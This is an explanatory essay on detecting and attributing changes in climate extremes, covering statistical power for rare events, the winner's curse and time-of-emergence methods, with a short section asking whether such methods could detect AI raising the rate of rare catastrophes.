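# Detecting and attributing changes in climate extremes, and what carries over to catastrophe risk from AI

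## What it means for an extreme to change

In climate science, detection and attribution is the study of whether some aspect of the climate has changed and, if so, what changed it. Changes in average temperature are comparatively easy to study because every day adds evidence. Heat waves, downpours, droughts and violent storms are harder because they are rare. Any one place has few of them on record, so a large change in their frequency can go undetected for decades. Climate scientists have developed several methods for dealing with this problem. These methods are also relevant to artificial intelligence, because anyone who wonders whether it is making some rare catastrophe more likely has the same problem with less data.

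What counts as extreme depends on the place and the season. A 33 °C afternoon is extreme in Edinburgh but ordinary in Seville. *AR6 WGI AnnexVII*, the glossary of the sixth assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, the United Nations body that reviews climate science), defines a weather event as extreme if it is rare for its location and time of year, normally at or beyond the 10th or 90th percentile of what observers have measured there. Most of the events that kill people or flood cities are much rarer than one in ten.

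### One thermometer

Suppose a weather station has recorded the highest temperature of each year for a century. In this invented example, the hundred values average 32 °C and have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 2 °C. If one year peaks at 30 °C and the next at 34 °C, ordinary weather can explain the difference. A high-pressure system may have stayed over the region for a week in the second summer, when the soil was already dry.

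Fluctuations like these, which would occur without human influence, are called natural variability. Much of this variability comes from within the atmosphere and ocean. The IPCC also includes the climate's response to natural outside influences, such as volcanic eruptions and changes in the Sun. An outside influence that pushes the climate in one direction is called a forcing. An eruption is therefore a natural forcing, and its effects are part of the background against which scientists look for the effects of human forcings, chiefly the rise in greenhouse gases.

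The return period of an event is the average time between events at least that large. If the station's yearly maxima follow a bell curve, the chance that a given year reaches 37 °C is about 0.6 per cent, which makes 37 °C a 160-year event. The phrase misleads people. It does not promise 160 quiet years after each such day, and two can fall in consecutive summers; it is only a yearly probability turned upside down. (Real yearly maxima do not quite follow a bell curve, and the difference matters a great deal for the rarest events, but the bell curve will do for now.)

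If the place warms by 1.5 °C and the spread stays the same, the whole curve shifts to the right. The chance of reaching 37 °C in a year rises from 0.6 to 4 per cent, so the 160-year event becomes a 25-year event, about six and a half times as frequent. The same shift can also be described by holding the probability fixed, in which case the temperature of the 160-year event rises from 37 °C to 38.5 °C. Allan, Arias and colleagues show both comparisons on one diagram in *Frequently Asked Questions*, a companion to the same IPCC assessment. "Six times as frequent" sounds far more alarming than "a degree and a half hotter", though here both describe the same change.

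The shift in this example has multiplied the frequency of the dangerous days by more than six, although it is smaller than the ordinary spread from year to year. By one common criterion, which requires the forced change to exceed the noise, it has not emerged from natural variability.

Sliding the curve along is a fair approximation for heat. Allan and colleagues write that hot extremes rise roughly in step with the local average in most places, though models project that they will rise faster than it in southern Europe and the Amazon basin and slower in northern Asia and Greenland. Observed shifts can be large. Carbon Brief's *Cited 21 July 2026* (2026) reports a figure from the Met Office, Britain's weather service, showing that the hottest day of the year in the part of England from Kent to Lincolnshire has been 4.5 °C hotter on average this decade than in 1961–90. This decade has had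 only a few summers so far, so some of that difference may be due to chance.

### Three questions about the same heat

Detection means determining whether the record has changed. The IPCC treats a change as detected when the probability that internal variability alone would have produced it is low, for example below 10 per cent. Detection does not require a reason for the change. The threshold is a convention, and a researcher who sets it at 5 per cent will detect fewer changes in the same data. If a test had little chance of catching a real change, its failure to detect one is weak evidence that nothing happened.

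Suppose the researcher has shown that the station's hottest days are hotter than they used to be. Greenhouse gases might be responsible, but so might a city that has grown up around the instrument, or cleaner air, since haze from burning fuel used to dim the sunlight over industrial regions. The trend at one thermometer could look much the same in each case. The IPCC defines attribution as evaluating how much several causes contributed to a change or an event, and stating how confident one is in the result. To do that, a scientist needs some expectation of what each cause would have done alone, which can't be read from a list of temperatures.

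For a single event, the question is how much the cause altered it. After a disaster, journalists usually ask this as "did climate change cause it?", which has no good answer because hot days also occurred before industrialization. Vestal (2026), in *WSU's Singh contributes to National Academies report on climate change, extreme weather*, quotes the climate scientist Deepti Singh as saying, "No single event is caused by climate change". Researchers can instead compare the actual world with a counterfactual world that lacks the cause under study. *How do scientists know if climate change made a heat wave*, by Smiley, Singh and colleagues, describes two ways of doing this. One compares how often such events happen today with how often they would happen in the counterfactual world. The other estimates how much warming changed the features of the event that happened, such as its peak temperature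 or rainfall.

The first study of this kind, on the European heat wave of 2003, looked at frequency. It compared the chance of crossing a temperature threshold with and without human influence. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the probability ratio, which was six and a half for the invented station. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, the 2003 heat wave study concluded that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk.

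The extreme heat in the Pacific Northwest of North America in 2021 is a harder case. World Weather Attribution, a consortium that analyses extreme weather soon after it strikes, estimated that it was a one-in-1,000-year event. According to Vestal, the researchers found that it was 2 °C hotter than a similar event would have been in the late nineteenth century, and concluded that it would have been at least 150 times less likely without human-caused warming.

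The 2 °C result is more reliable than the counterfactual return period. If the 1,000 years refers to today's climate, that period is at least 150,000 years. No thermometer record is long enough to check such a number, which depends on the curve the researchers fitted and how it behaves far beyond the data. Inside Climate News' *As Climate Extremes Collide, Attribution Science Evolves* describes the same heat as impossible without warming, and the data can hardly distinguish "impossible" from "once in 150,000 years" that far into the tail. Vestal adds that later studies disagreed on the exact contribution of warming but agreed that it had made the heat worse and substantially more likely.

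### Where the counterfactual world comes from

Nobody can observe the counterfactual world, so scientists usually simulate it with a climate model, a computer program that represents the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice through the laws of physics. Modellers divide the globe into boxes and give each one a temperature, a humidity, a wind and so on. The program then calculates how these change over one short interval after another, through simulated decades. Forecasters use models of the same family to predict tomorrow's weather. Because the amount of greenhouse gas in the air is an input, modellers can run the same model once with the observed rise and once with the gases held at their pre-industrial level, without changing the physics. Weather is chaotic, so a single run of each would be weak evidence. Modellers therefore repeat each run many times from slightly different starting conditions.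 The resulting set of runs, called a large ensemble, can contain thousands of simulated hottest days, compared with a hundred in the real station's record.

More runs reduce the uncertainty that comes from chance, but they don't reduce an error in the model itself, since every run repeats it. The program cannot calculate anything smaller than a box, such as a single thundercloud, so modellers put in an estimate of its overall effect. In west Africa such estimates seem to work badly. Floods there killed around 100 people in late June 2026, and the attribution analysis found that climate change had made the three-day burst of rain about five times more likely. Its lead author, Joyce Kimutai, told Carbon Brief that the observations held a strong signal that the models did not reproduce. She blames the models, most of which were built by scientists in the global north without expertise in tropical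 weather. A sceptic could instead attribute the mismatch to a chance series of wet years in a short record. Extra runs of the same models could not show which explanation is right.

### Confidence by kind of event

In July 2026 a committee of 14 experts reviewed the whole field for the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private bodies that advise the American government. Their report, *Attribution of Extreme Weather and Climate Events and Their Impacts* (2026), updates one from 2016. Its main result, as given in the accompanying news release, *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), is that confidence is highest for extreme heat and cold and for other events that a warming atmosphere strongly influences, such as large-scale heavy rain. Confidence is lowest for severe convective storms (thunderstorms and tornadoes) and wherever observations are scarce.

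A chart in the report ranks kinds of extreme events by how well scientists understand the effect of climate change on them, and by the committee's confidence in attributing a particular event. According to VX News' *National Academies of Science, Engineering, and Medicine Attributes Extreme Weather*, heat ranks highest on both measures, followed by cold and large-scale heavy rain. Droughts, tropical cyclones and wildfires are in the middle. Extreme snow and ice and the large storms of the middle latitudes rank lower, and severe convective storms rank last.

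The ranking of extremes by confidence in attribution has not changed much in ten years. In 2016 the National Academies also put heat and cold first, followed by drought and heavy rain, and had little or no confidence for convective or mid-latitude storms. The evidence for the top-ranked extremes has grown since then. According to Claims Journal's *Scientists Affirm Climate Change Fuels Extreme Weather* (2026), attributing heat is now so routine that the research group Climate Central publishes automated maps of how much warming has changed the odds of each day's temperature.

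Physics explains most of the ranking. The world is about 1.3 °C warmer than before industrialisation, so heat waves start from a higher temperature. The link between warming and heavy rain is nearly as direct. Allan and colleagues note that air near the surface holds about 7 per cent more water vapour for each degree of warming, so a storm can produce more rain. Tornadoes depend on winds and instabilities over a few kilometres, which global models do not resolve. Tornado records are also poor, so researchers have little data against which to test a better model. Smiley and colleagues, who all served on the committee, warn against treating low confidence as a finding that climate change has no influence. Climate change may be altering tornadoes considerably, but researchers cannot yet determine whether it is with the methods they have.

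It is less clear how confidently hurricanes can be attributed to climate change, and accounts of the report differ. Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that confidence in attributing specific hurricanes or typhoons remains low, while Smiley and colleagues call it "relatively high" for the contribution of climate change to tropical cyclones. The two statements probably concern different aspects of these storms. Extra water vapour increases rainfall, and studies of Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017, put the increase at roughly 20 to 38 per cent. Whether a storm forms and where it goes depend on the circulation of the atmosphere, which responds to warming less directly. Similarly, the committee can attribute the hot, dry weather that favours large fires, Inside Climate News reports, but the behaviour of an individual fire is harder to attribute.

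Some scientists, including Mann (2026) in *Comments on National Academy of Sciences Report on Climate Change*, think the committee was too timid. Mann objects to its treatment of his research on the jet stream, the band of fast wind high above the middle latitudes. In some summers, waves in the jet stream grow large and stall, and so does the weather beneath them. He and his colleagues found that these episodes had tripled in half a century, to about three a summer, and tied the increase to human-caused warming. The committee wrote that the link was not yet definitive. Mann's objection should be read with some caution because he is judging how his own work was received. His further point, that current models capture these stalled waves poorly, holds whoever is right about the trend. If a model lacks a mechanism, both of its simulated worlds lack it, so the difference between them cannot include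 its effect.

Critics on the other side have mostly questioned the panel's motives. Eos reports that on the day the panel first met, Roger Pielke Jr. of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, dismissed its work as "stealth advocacy" for people suing over climate change. Lawyers may well use the findings, since dozens of suits against energy companies depend on such questions, but that doesn't affect whether the estimates are correct.

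### The same question about AI

A catastrophe that AI helped to cause, such as an engineered pandemic, would resemble the tornado more than the heat wave. There are almost no such events on record, and no one has a tested model of the process that would produce them. Suppose that some kind of catastrophe used to have a return period of 160 years and that AI has cut it to 25, the same change as at the invented weather station. About two times in three, the next ten years would still pass without one. Someone who only counted catastrophes would then see no reason for alarm, and in the remaining third of cases would learn of the change only when a catastrophe happened. Climate scientists can sometimes avoid this problem by using evidence other than the count. Could their methods reveal that AI was raising the rate of rare catastrophes before one happened?

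## How often a real change in rare events would be detected

The simplest way to find out whether a kind of disaster has become more frequent is to count the disasters. Statisticians can calculate how likely such a count is to detect a real change.

In 2003 Christoph Frei of ETH Zurich used a random number generator to simulate two centuries of torrential rain, each averaging one event every two years. Both appear in *Camouflage, Bluff, or Real?*, an information sheet from STARDEX, a European research project on extremes. Anyone who had only the event counts would have misjudged how the probability of an event changed in each century. In the first, the probability stayed constant, but more events happened to fall near the end, so the fitted trend line more than doubled. In the second, the probability doubled, but fewer events happened to fall near the end, so the trend line went down.

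### False alarms and missed changes

In the first of Frei's centuries, a test would give a false alarm, and in the second it would miss a real change. Researchers set the probability of a false alarm in advance by choosing a significance level, usually 5 per cent. Statistical power is the probability that the test detects a change of a given size when the change is real. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* lists two ways to raise power without collecting more data: measuring more precisely and studying a larger effect. Neither helps much with hurricane counts, because a whole-number count leaves little room for more precise measurement and researchers can't choose how much the climate changes. They therefore need more data, which usually means more years of records.

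If events occur independently at a steady average rate, the yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution. At an average of one event a year, about 37 per cent of years have none, 37 per cent have one, 18 per cent have two and 8 per cent have more. The variance of a Poisson count (the square of its standard deviation) equals its average, so the standard deviation is the square root of the average. The count for a period expected to contain 100 events will typically be off by about 10, or 10 per cent, but if only four are expected it will typically be off by about two, or 50 per cent. Hurricanes striking the mainland United States come close to this pattern. Loehle and Staehling (2020), in *Hurricane trend detection*, found an average of 1.75 a year from 1851 to 2017, with a variance of 2.0.

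Suppose a certain kind of flood has long averaged one a year, and the rate then rises by a fifth, to 1.2 a year. If the rate had not changed, a researcher would expect ten floods over the next ten years, and chance would produce 16 or more in just under 5 per cent of decades. She therefore decides to declare a rise if she counts at least 16. At the new rate she should expect 12 floods, and her test would detect the rise only about 16 per cent of the time.

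### How many years it takes to detect a step

A short formula gives the approximate number of years she would need for a better chance of detecting the change. The spread of a Poisson count depends on its average, so counts at the old and new rates have different amounts of noise. Taking square roots makes the noise nearly the same for both. Near a count of m, each extra event adds about 1/(2√m) to the square root. A typical chance fluctuation is √m events, so it moves the square root by about √m × 1/(2√m), which is one half for any m. Unless the count is very small, its square root therefore approximately follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one half.

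Let a be the known old rate per year, b the new rate, and n the number of years of counting since the change. The total count averages na at the old rate and nb at the new one, so its square root centres on √(na) or √(nb). The researcher declares a rise when the square root is more than z₁ standard deviations above the old centre, a distance of z₁/2. For a 5 per cent test that looks only for rises, z₁ is 1.645, because 5 per cent of a bell curve lies beyond that point. For 80 per cent power, the new centre must in turn be z₂/2 above her threshold. Here z₂ is 0.84, because 80 per cent of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The two centres must therefore be this far apart:

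√(nb) − √(na) = (z₁ + z₂)/2

Solving for n gives the number of years:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / [4(√b − √a)²]

*Sample Size*, a function in an add-on package for the statistical software R, uses the same formula. For the floods, (z₁ + z₂)² is 6.18. The square root of 1.2 is 1.0954, so the denominator is 4 × 0.0954², or 0.0364, and n is about 170 years. Over that time, the new rate would produce 204 floods on average and the old rate 170, give or take 13. If the researcher tested at 1 per cent to get fewer false alarms, she would need about 275 years.

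The table applies the formula, at 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power, to events of different rarity.

| Old frequency | Years to detect a 20% rise | Years to detect a 50% rise | Years to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | 170 | 31 | 9 |
| One in 10 years | 1,700 | 310 | 90 |
| One in 50 years | 8,500 | 1,500 | 450 |

The statistical power to detect a change depends on the number of events, and events that are ten times as rare take ten times as long to collect. The size of the change matters even more. At the hypothetical weather station, the rate rose from one event in 160 years to one in 25, as did the catastrophe rate compared with it. Detecting even that large an increase from counts alone would take a little over a century.

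The hurricane scientist Kerry Emanuel writes in *Critique of Chapter 6 "Extreme Weather" in the DOE review* (2025) that, as a rule of thumb, robustly detecting a change in once-in-50-years events requires about 500 years of observations. He chose that rarity because societies adapt to frequent events, so events rarer than this usually do most of the long-term damage in any one region. He doesn't say how large a change he has in mind. By the formula, 500 years would be about right for detecting a doubling in frequency but far too short for detecting a 20% increase.

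All these figures assume the researcher knows the old rate exactly. If she has to estimate it from an earlier record of the same length, the noise in that record doubles the required number of years. For the floods, she would need about 340 years before the change and another 340 after it.

### Gradual changes in real records

The formula also assumes that the rate jumps once and then stays constant. Rates that respond to warming rise gradually, so much of the record comes from years when the rate had changed little.

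Emanuel critiqued the "DOE review", a draft report that the US energy secretary had commissioned. The draft noted that the number of hurricanes striking the mainland United States shows no statistically significant trend since 1920. Emanuel agreed, but tested how likely the record was to show a trend if there was one. He generated 10,000 artificial series for the years 1920 to 2024, with an average of 2.2 hurricanes a year, Poisson noise and a steady rise totalling 20 per cent. Only about 12 per cent of the series had a significant upward trend. With a rise of 50 per cent, the proportion was still only 40 per cent.

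A sudden 20 per cent step from a known rate of 2.2 hurricanes a year would have taken about 77 years to detect with 80 per cent power. Emanuel's series are longer than that, but a trend test has to estimate both the starting level and the slope from the same noisy counts. Over 105 years, chance alone typically makes the two ends of the fitted line differ by about 0.5 hurricanes a year, which is more than the 20 per cent rise of about 0.4.

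Emanuel calls Poisson noise a minimum, since real counts also vary with the ocean and with human influences other than greenhouse gases. Loehle and Staehling found some evidence of this extra variation in the landfall record, which contains stronger short-term trends than random series with the same average. This suggests that active years tend to cluster. In their simulations, an upward trend had to reach about 0.7 hurricanes a year per century to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected over 167 years. That is a rise of nearly 1.2 hurricanes a year over the whole record, against an average of 1.75. They say the same slope would be enough for any average between 1 and 21 storms a year, which is hard to reconcile with Poisson counts, because Poisson noise grows with the square root of the average.

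Whether a trend is significant can depend heavily on the choice of dates. For major hurricanes in the whole Atlantic, Loehle and Staehling found a significant fall from 1950 to 1989, a significant rise from 1982 to 2009, and no significant trend from 1950 to 2018. A 5 per cent false alarm rate applies to a test chosen before looking at the data. Someone who can pick the first and last years will find "significant" trends much more often. The fall and the rise may still be more than chance, since there is recent evidence, cited by Emanuel, that sulphate pollution caused the quiet period in the 1970s and 1980s.

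Heavy rain is easier to study than hurricanes because even rain heavy enough to fall only once a month provides far more events. Frei and Schär (2001), in *Detection probability of trends in rare events*, simulated 100-year records of the number of heavy-rain days in a season and calculated how often a trend test would detect a gradual change. When the frequency changed by a factor of 1.5, the test had a 0.6 probability of detecting the change for rain that falls on average once in 30 days, and a 0.2 probability for rain that falls once in 100 days. A season has about 90 days, so a 100-year record contains roughly 300 of the more common events and 90 of the rarer ones.

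Even the 100-day events are common compared with disasters. In *Climate dynamics and extreme events*, Frei and colleagues give results from the same method for rain days with a one-year return period. A 100-year record of a single season typically contains about 25 such days, and the test detects a doubling in their frequency with a probability of only 0.2. A 150-year record is still too short to detect a doubling reliably.

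Frei, in *Statistical limitations for diagnosing changes in extremes from climate model simulations*, tested how well changes can be detected using the sizes of events, which a count ignores, by fitting curves to the yearly maxima in two 30-year samples. A doubling in the frequency of 5-year events was significant about half the time, compared with less than 20 per cent of the time for 50-year events. With 90 years in each sample, the chance of detecting a doubling of the 5-year events rose above 90 per cent. However, even a tripling of the 50-year events would be missed more often than not.

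### What a non-significant trend means

A non-significant result does not rule out a trend, and how strongly it counts against one depends on the power of the test. If hurricane landfalls had not changed, Emanuel's test would find no significant rise at least 95 times in 100. If they had risen by 20 per cent, it would still miss the rise 88 times in 100. These probabilities are so close that a non-significant result barely helps distinguish the two cases. If the test had 80 per cent power, it would miss a rise of that size only 20 times in 100, and a non-significant result would be good evidence against it.

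Emanuel points out that scientists have never agreed that warming should increase the number of hurricanes, so the lack of a trend is not evidence of a hidden rise either. The predictions he defends are about how much rain hurricanes bring, what proportion become intense and how fast they strengthen.

Frei and Schär examined records from 113 Swiss rain gauges for 1901 to 1994. They found significant increases in rain with a 30-day return period in autumn and winter at many of the stations, but most trends for rain with a return period above 100 days were not significant. The test is much weaker for the rarer events, so this result could have occurred even if both had increased in frequency by the same proportion.

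At the Oka weather station in Quebec, a trend in extreme rainfall became statistically significant only when researchers added another decade of data. Ouranos' *Detecting trends in series of extremes* reports tests on the heaviest daily rainfall of each year, starting in 1953. After 50 years, in 2002, chance alone would have produced a trend at least as strong about 22 per cent of the time, so a researcher would have reported no significant trend. After 60 years the figure was 3.4 per cent, and the yearly maximum now appears to be rising by about 4 per cent a decade. Repeating a test as data arrive also makes a false alarm more likely, so one such station is an illustration rather than proof.

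Even a record with no events is weaker evidence of a low rate than it seems. According to Columbia University's notes, the 95 per cent upper limit on the yearly rate after n years without an event is 3/n. At that rate, the average count over n years would be three, and a Poisson count that averages three is zero about 5 per cent of the time. Fifty years without some kind of disaster therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates higher than about one in 17 years.

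### Why weak tests exaggerate the changes they detect

The researcher with ten years of floods would declare a rise only if she counted at least 16, or 1.6 a year, which looks like a rise of 60 per cent. The true rise is 20 per cent, so whenever she detects it, the raw count overstates it by a factor of at least three. This is because she can detect the rise only in decades that happen to have at least four more floods than the 12 expected at the true rate.

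Much the same happens in Emanuel's simulation. For a rise to be statistically significant in a series that short, the fitted annual count has to increase by about one hurricane over the series, from roughly 1.7 to 2.7. The increase he built into the simulation was from about 2.0 to 2.4. Any series that passed the test would therefore overstate the increase by a factor of about two and a half or more.

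Statisticians sometimes call this the winner's curse. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, measure it with an exaggeration ratio, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. At 80 per cent power the ratio is only 1.12. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50 per cent, and below about 10 per cent a significant estimate also has a substantial chance of having the wrong sign. One of their examples is a study reporting that very attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a girl as their first child. With that sample, a difference had to exceed 6.5 points to be significant. Other research on the sex ratio suggests that any true difference would be well under one point. Even if it were a full point, the significant estimates would exaggerate it eightfold on average, and about one in five would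 have the wrong sign.

*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) shows that when power is below 50 per cent, the confidence intervals around significant results contain the true value less often than they should, so they do not make up for the exaggeration in the estimates. The paper also warns that stricter significance levels can make the exaggeration worse, because they reduce power.

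Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, criticizes Gelman and Carlin's measures, arguing that the one for wrong signs is conceptually incoherent and that other methods explain the inflation of estimates better. Gelman replied that he still recommends the measures to people who select results by significance, though he rarely needs them himself because he rarely selects results that way. Both Lakens and Gelman accept that selecting on significance inflates estimates from weak studies. A researcher can avoid this bias by reporting every estimate with its uncertainty, whether or not it is significant.

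To work out how much a study exaggerates a change, a researcher needs an estimate of the true change. Gelman and Carlin insist that this estimate come from outside the data, because one from the same noisy record may already be inflated. For a record as short as that of US hurricanes, it would have to come from physics and climate models.

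## Time of emergence

The time of emergence of a forced change is the date from which it stands out from natural variability by a stated criterion. Researchers can roughly predict this date using estimates from physics and climate models of how fast the change is growing. A record with no significant trend is good evidence against the estimated growth rate only if the predicted date is long past.

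Researchers calculate the date in three main ways, and for the same place the answers can differ by decades.

### A threshold for the signal-to-noise ratio

The simplest method is to divide the forced change by the standard deviation of natural variability, then find the first year in which this signal-to-noise ratio passes a threshold, usually 1 or 2. If yearly temperatures follow a bell curve, an average year at a ratio of 1 is as warm as a one-in-six year used to be, and at a ratio of 2 it is as warm as a one-in-44 year used to be. The invented weather station has a ratio of 0.75, so its signal has not emerged at either threshold.

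Hawkins and Sutton (2012), in *Time of emergence of climate signals*, applied the method to average temperatures in 15 climate models. To estimate the signal at each place, they assumed that local temperature rises in proportion to a smoothed curve of global temperature. They defined the noise as the year-to-year spread in a control run, a long simulation with pre-industrial conditions. They measured warming relative to the 1986–2005 average. In the median model, many tropical regions passed a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 within about a decade of the study and a ratio of 2 before 2030. Many places outside the tropics did not reach 2 until after 2060.

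Researchers chose the signal-to-noise ratio because people, crops and ecosystems have adapted to the variability of their own climate, and the worst effects are likely to come when conditions move outside it. Planners therefore have good reason to care about the ratio, but passing a ratio of 1 or 2 does not correspond to any fixed level of statistical confidence.

### When a trend becomes significant

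In *Quantifying the Lead Time Required for a Linear Trend to Emerge*, Li, Thompson and colleagues calculate how many years of data a researcher needs before a steady trend becomes statistically significant.

Let the temperature rise by b degrees a year, with yearly noise of standard deviation σ, and let the researcher fit a straight line to n years of data. If the noise in each year is independent, the variance of the fitted slope is σ² divided by the sum of the squared distances of the years from their midpoint. For n consecutive years that sum is (n³ − n)/12. The standard error of the slope, which is the typical size of its chance error, is therefore

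SE = σ√[12/(n³ − n)] ≈ σ√(12/n³)

Doubling the length of the record reduces the standard error by a factor of nearly three, because there are more data points and they span a longer time.

Noise sometimes has a memory, so that a warm year tends to follow a warm year. Let r be the correlation between one year's noise and the next. If each year's noise is r times the previous year's plus a fresh random part, n years contain about as much information as n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent years. This multiplies the variance of the slope by (1 + r)/(1 − r). The trend becomes significant when b equals t standard errors, where t is about 2 for the usual 95 per cent confidence. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

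n³ ≈ 12t²(σ/b)²(1 + r)/(1 − r)

Li and colleagues' full equation also includes small corrections that matter mainly for short records or strong memory. When r is zero and t is 2, the formula above reduces to their simplified version, n ≈ 3.6(σ/b)^(2/3).

At a place that warms by 0.02 °C a year, with noise of 0.5 °C and no memory from one year to the next (r = 0), σ/b is 25, n³ is 48 × 625 = 30,000, and n is about 31 years. If r were 0.5, n would be about 45 years. Li and colleagues found little year-to-year memory at most places on land.

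Their example is the winter half of the year near London, where they report a trend of 0.02 °C a year, noise of 0.6 °C and a lead time of 41 years from 1970. That trend and noise give only 35 years. Rounding probably explains the difference, since a trend of 0.016 °C a year gives 41 years. It also gives the 74 years they report for London to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.

The formula was checked against 30 runs of one climate model that differed only in natural variability. When the true trend is two standard errors above zero, about 97.5 per cent of possible histories should show some warming, so the check used the year from which at least 29 of the 30 runs had a warming trend. The resulting map closely resembled the one from the formula.

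If the true trend is exactly two standard errors, the fitted trend will by chance fall below that level, and so not be significant, in about half of all records. The statistical power at the calculated date is therefore about 50 per cent. Raising it to 80 per cent means replacing t with 2.84, which lengthens the wait in the example from 31 years to 39.

The next table compares the two methods for a trend of 0.02 °C a year and no memory.

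| Noise (standard deviation) | Years to a ratio of 1 | Years to a significant trend | Years to a ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 °C | 10 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.5 °C | 25 | 31 | 50 |
| 1 °C | 50 | 49 | 100 |
| 2 °C | 100 | 78 | 200 |

Doubling the noise doubles the time needed to reach a given signal-to-noise ratio, but lengthens the time needed to detect a significant trend by only about 60 per cent. This is because the ratio compares the change with the spread of single years, which stays the same however long the record is, while the standard error of a trend shrinks as data accumulate. In a noisy place, researchers can therefore detect a trend long before the ratio reaches 2, and sometimes before it reaches 1.

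The formula assumes a straight-line trend and bell-shaped noise with a constant spread. Li and colleagues consider a straight line reasonable for warming over periods of up to about 50 years, so the longest waits in the table are only illustrations. The formula does not suit yearly counts of a rare disaster, most of which are zero.

### Comparing whole distributions

Yearly extremes of temperature and rain often do not follow a bell curve, and their spread may change along with their average. In *The timing of anthropogenic emergence in simulated climate extremes*, King, Donat and colleagues (2015) therefore used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Schuhen, Iles and colleagues (2026) used the same test on newer models in *Emergence of climate change signal in CMIP6 extreme indices*.

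The test compares a baseline period with a recent one. For every possible temperature, the researcher calculates the proportion of baseline years that peaked below it and the proportion of recent years that did. The test statistic, D, is the largest difference between the two proportions at any temperature. With m baseline years and n recent years, the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level if

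D > 1.358√[(m + n)/(mn)]

Schuhen and colleagues compared the 51 years from 1850 to 1900 with 20-year windows, so D had to exceed 0.36 for a change to be significant. If half of the baseline years peaked below 32 °C but only two of the latest 20 did, D would be at least 0.4.

When two bell curves of equal spread have averages about 0.9 standard deviations apart, the widest gap between them is 0.36. Chance differences between the samples usually widen the gap, so the test will often detect a smaller shift. This criterion is therefore somewhat easier to meet than a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 for a simple shift in the average.

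The researchers then moved the window forward one year at a time. Schuhen and colleagues had 181 windows from 1901 to 2100, so even in an unchanging climate about nine should look different by chance. These would tend to cluster, since neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 years. To avoid mistaking such a cluster for emergence, both teams required the change to last. King and colleagues accepted a date only if every later window also differed from the baseline. Schuhen and colleagues required 95 per cent of later windows to differ, so that a few exceptions could not postpone the date by decades. Both teams rejected dates near the end of the simulations, when too few windows remained to tell whether a change would last.

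Because of the permanence rule, nobody can identify emergence in observations until long afterwards. King and colleagues tried with the long temperature record for central England and found no clear permanent emergence, partly because the record stops at the present. They also examined several other long station records, but some had changes in instruments, which can look like an early change in climate, and others had too little documentation of the station's history.

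The test is also less useful for studying catastrophes because it is better at detecting a shift in the middle of a distribution than a change in its tail. Schuhen and colleagues decided against tests that are more sensitive to the tails because they would have taken too much computing time, though a small trial gave similar results. Both teams also studied fairly common extremes, such as the hottest day of each season or year. King and colleagues say that samples of much rarer events would have been too small. Researchers therefore can't treat the emergence date for the hottest day of the year as the date when a change in the frequency of 50-year heat waves becomes detectable.

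### When extremes emerge

King and colleagues analyzed 23 runs of six climate models, using a baseline of 1860–1910 and assuming high future emissions. In these simulations, both hot and cold extremes had already emerged over much of the world's land. They generally emerged later than seasonal average temperatures because extremes vary more from year to year. Extreme rain and snow emerged much later, and over most land they did not emerge by the end of this century. The main exception was winter precipitation in northern Eurasia and North America.

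To check that human influence explained these dates, the team applied the method to average temperatures in runs with only natural forcings. At every location, most of those runs showed no emergence.

Schuhen and colleagues extended the analysis to 21 models and 27 yearly measures of extremes, or indices, 16 for temperature and 11 for precipitation. The table gives the results for some of these indices. Each date is the first year of a 20-year window, so 1990 means 1990 to 2009.

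| Index | When it emerges in the simulations |
|---|---|
| Share of unusually warm or cold nights | From 1910–1930 in some tropical regions; 1970–1990 in the northern middle and high latitudes |
| Warmest night of the year | 1930–1990 in the tropics; 1990–2010 in the northern middle and high latitudes |
| Coldest night of the year | 1970–2010 in most regions |
| Days with more than 10 mm of precipitation | From 2010–2030 in a few regions, only with high emissions |
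| Wettest day of the year | After 2030 in a few regions, only with high emissions |

Most of the temperature indices emerged before 2015 in most regions, so future emissions make little difference to those dates, but they matter a great deal for precipitation. The wettest day emerges in the far north, central Africa and the Tibetan Plateau with high emissions, but does not emerge in any region in the weighted median of the models with low emissions.

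The share of warm nights emerges earlier than the temperature of the warmest night, probably because it uses every night of the year, which averages out much of the weather. Among the precipitation indices, those that measure rarer events emerge later. The number of days with more than 20 mm emerges later than the number with more than 10 mm, which emerges later than the number with at least 1 mm. The amount of rain on the wettest 1 per cent of days also emerges later than the amount on the wettest 5 per cent.

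A larger change can emerge later if the quantity varies more from year to year. In the simulations, the percentage increase in rainfall on the year's wettest day is 1.5 to 2 times that in average wet-day rainfall, but the increase in the average emerges earlier and in more regions. A single storm can determine the yearly maximum, whereas the average uses every wet day of the year.

For the same reason, warming does not necessarily emerge first in the places that warm most. With high emissions, the coldest night of the year warms by up to 15 °C in the far north and the northern middle latitudes by the end of this century, but the change emerges earlier in many tropical regions that warm much less. Li and colleagues estimate the year-to-year noise in winter temperature at about 0.2 °C near Jakarta and 2 °C in central Siberia. If Jakarta warmed by 0.02 °C a year, its trend would become significant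 after about 17 years. If Siberia warmed three times as fast, its trend would take about 38 years. Siberia would have to warm ten times as fast as Jakarta for its trend to become significant as soon.

A strong enough signal can emerge early despite high noise. Hawkins and Sutton found that the warming signal in the central Arctic emerges 5 to 10 years earlier in the colder half of the year than in the warmer half, mainly because the region warms more in the colder months.

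### What moves the date

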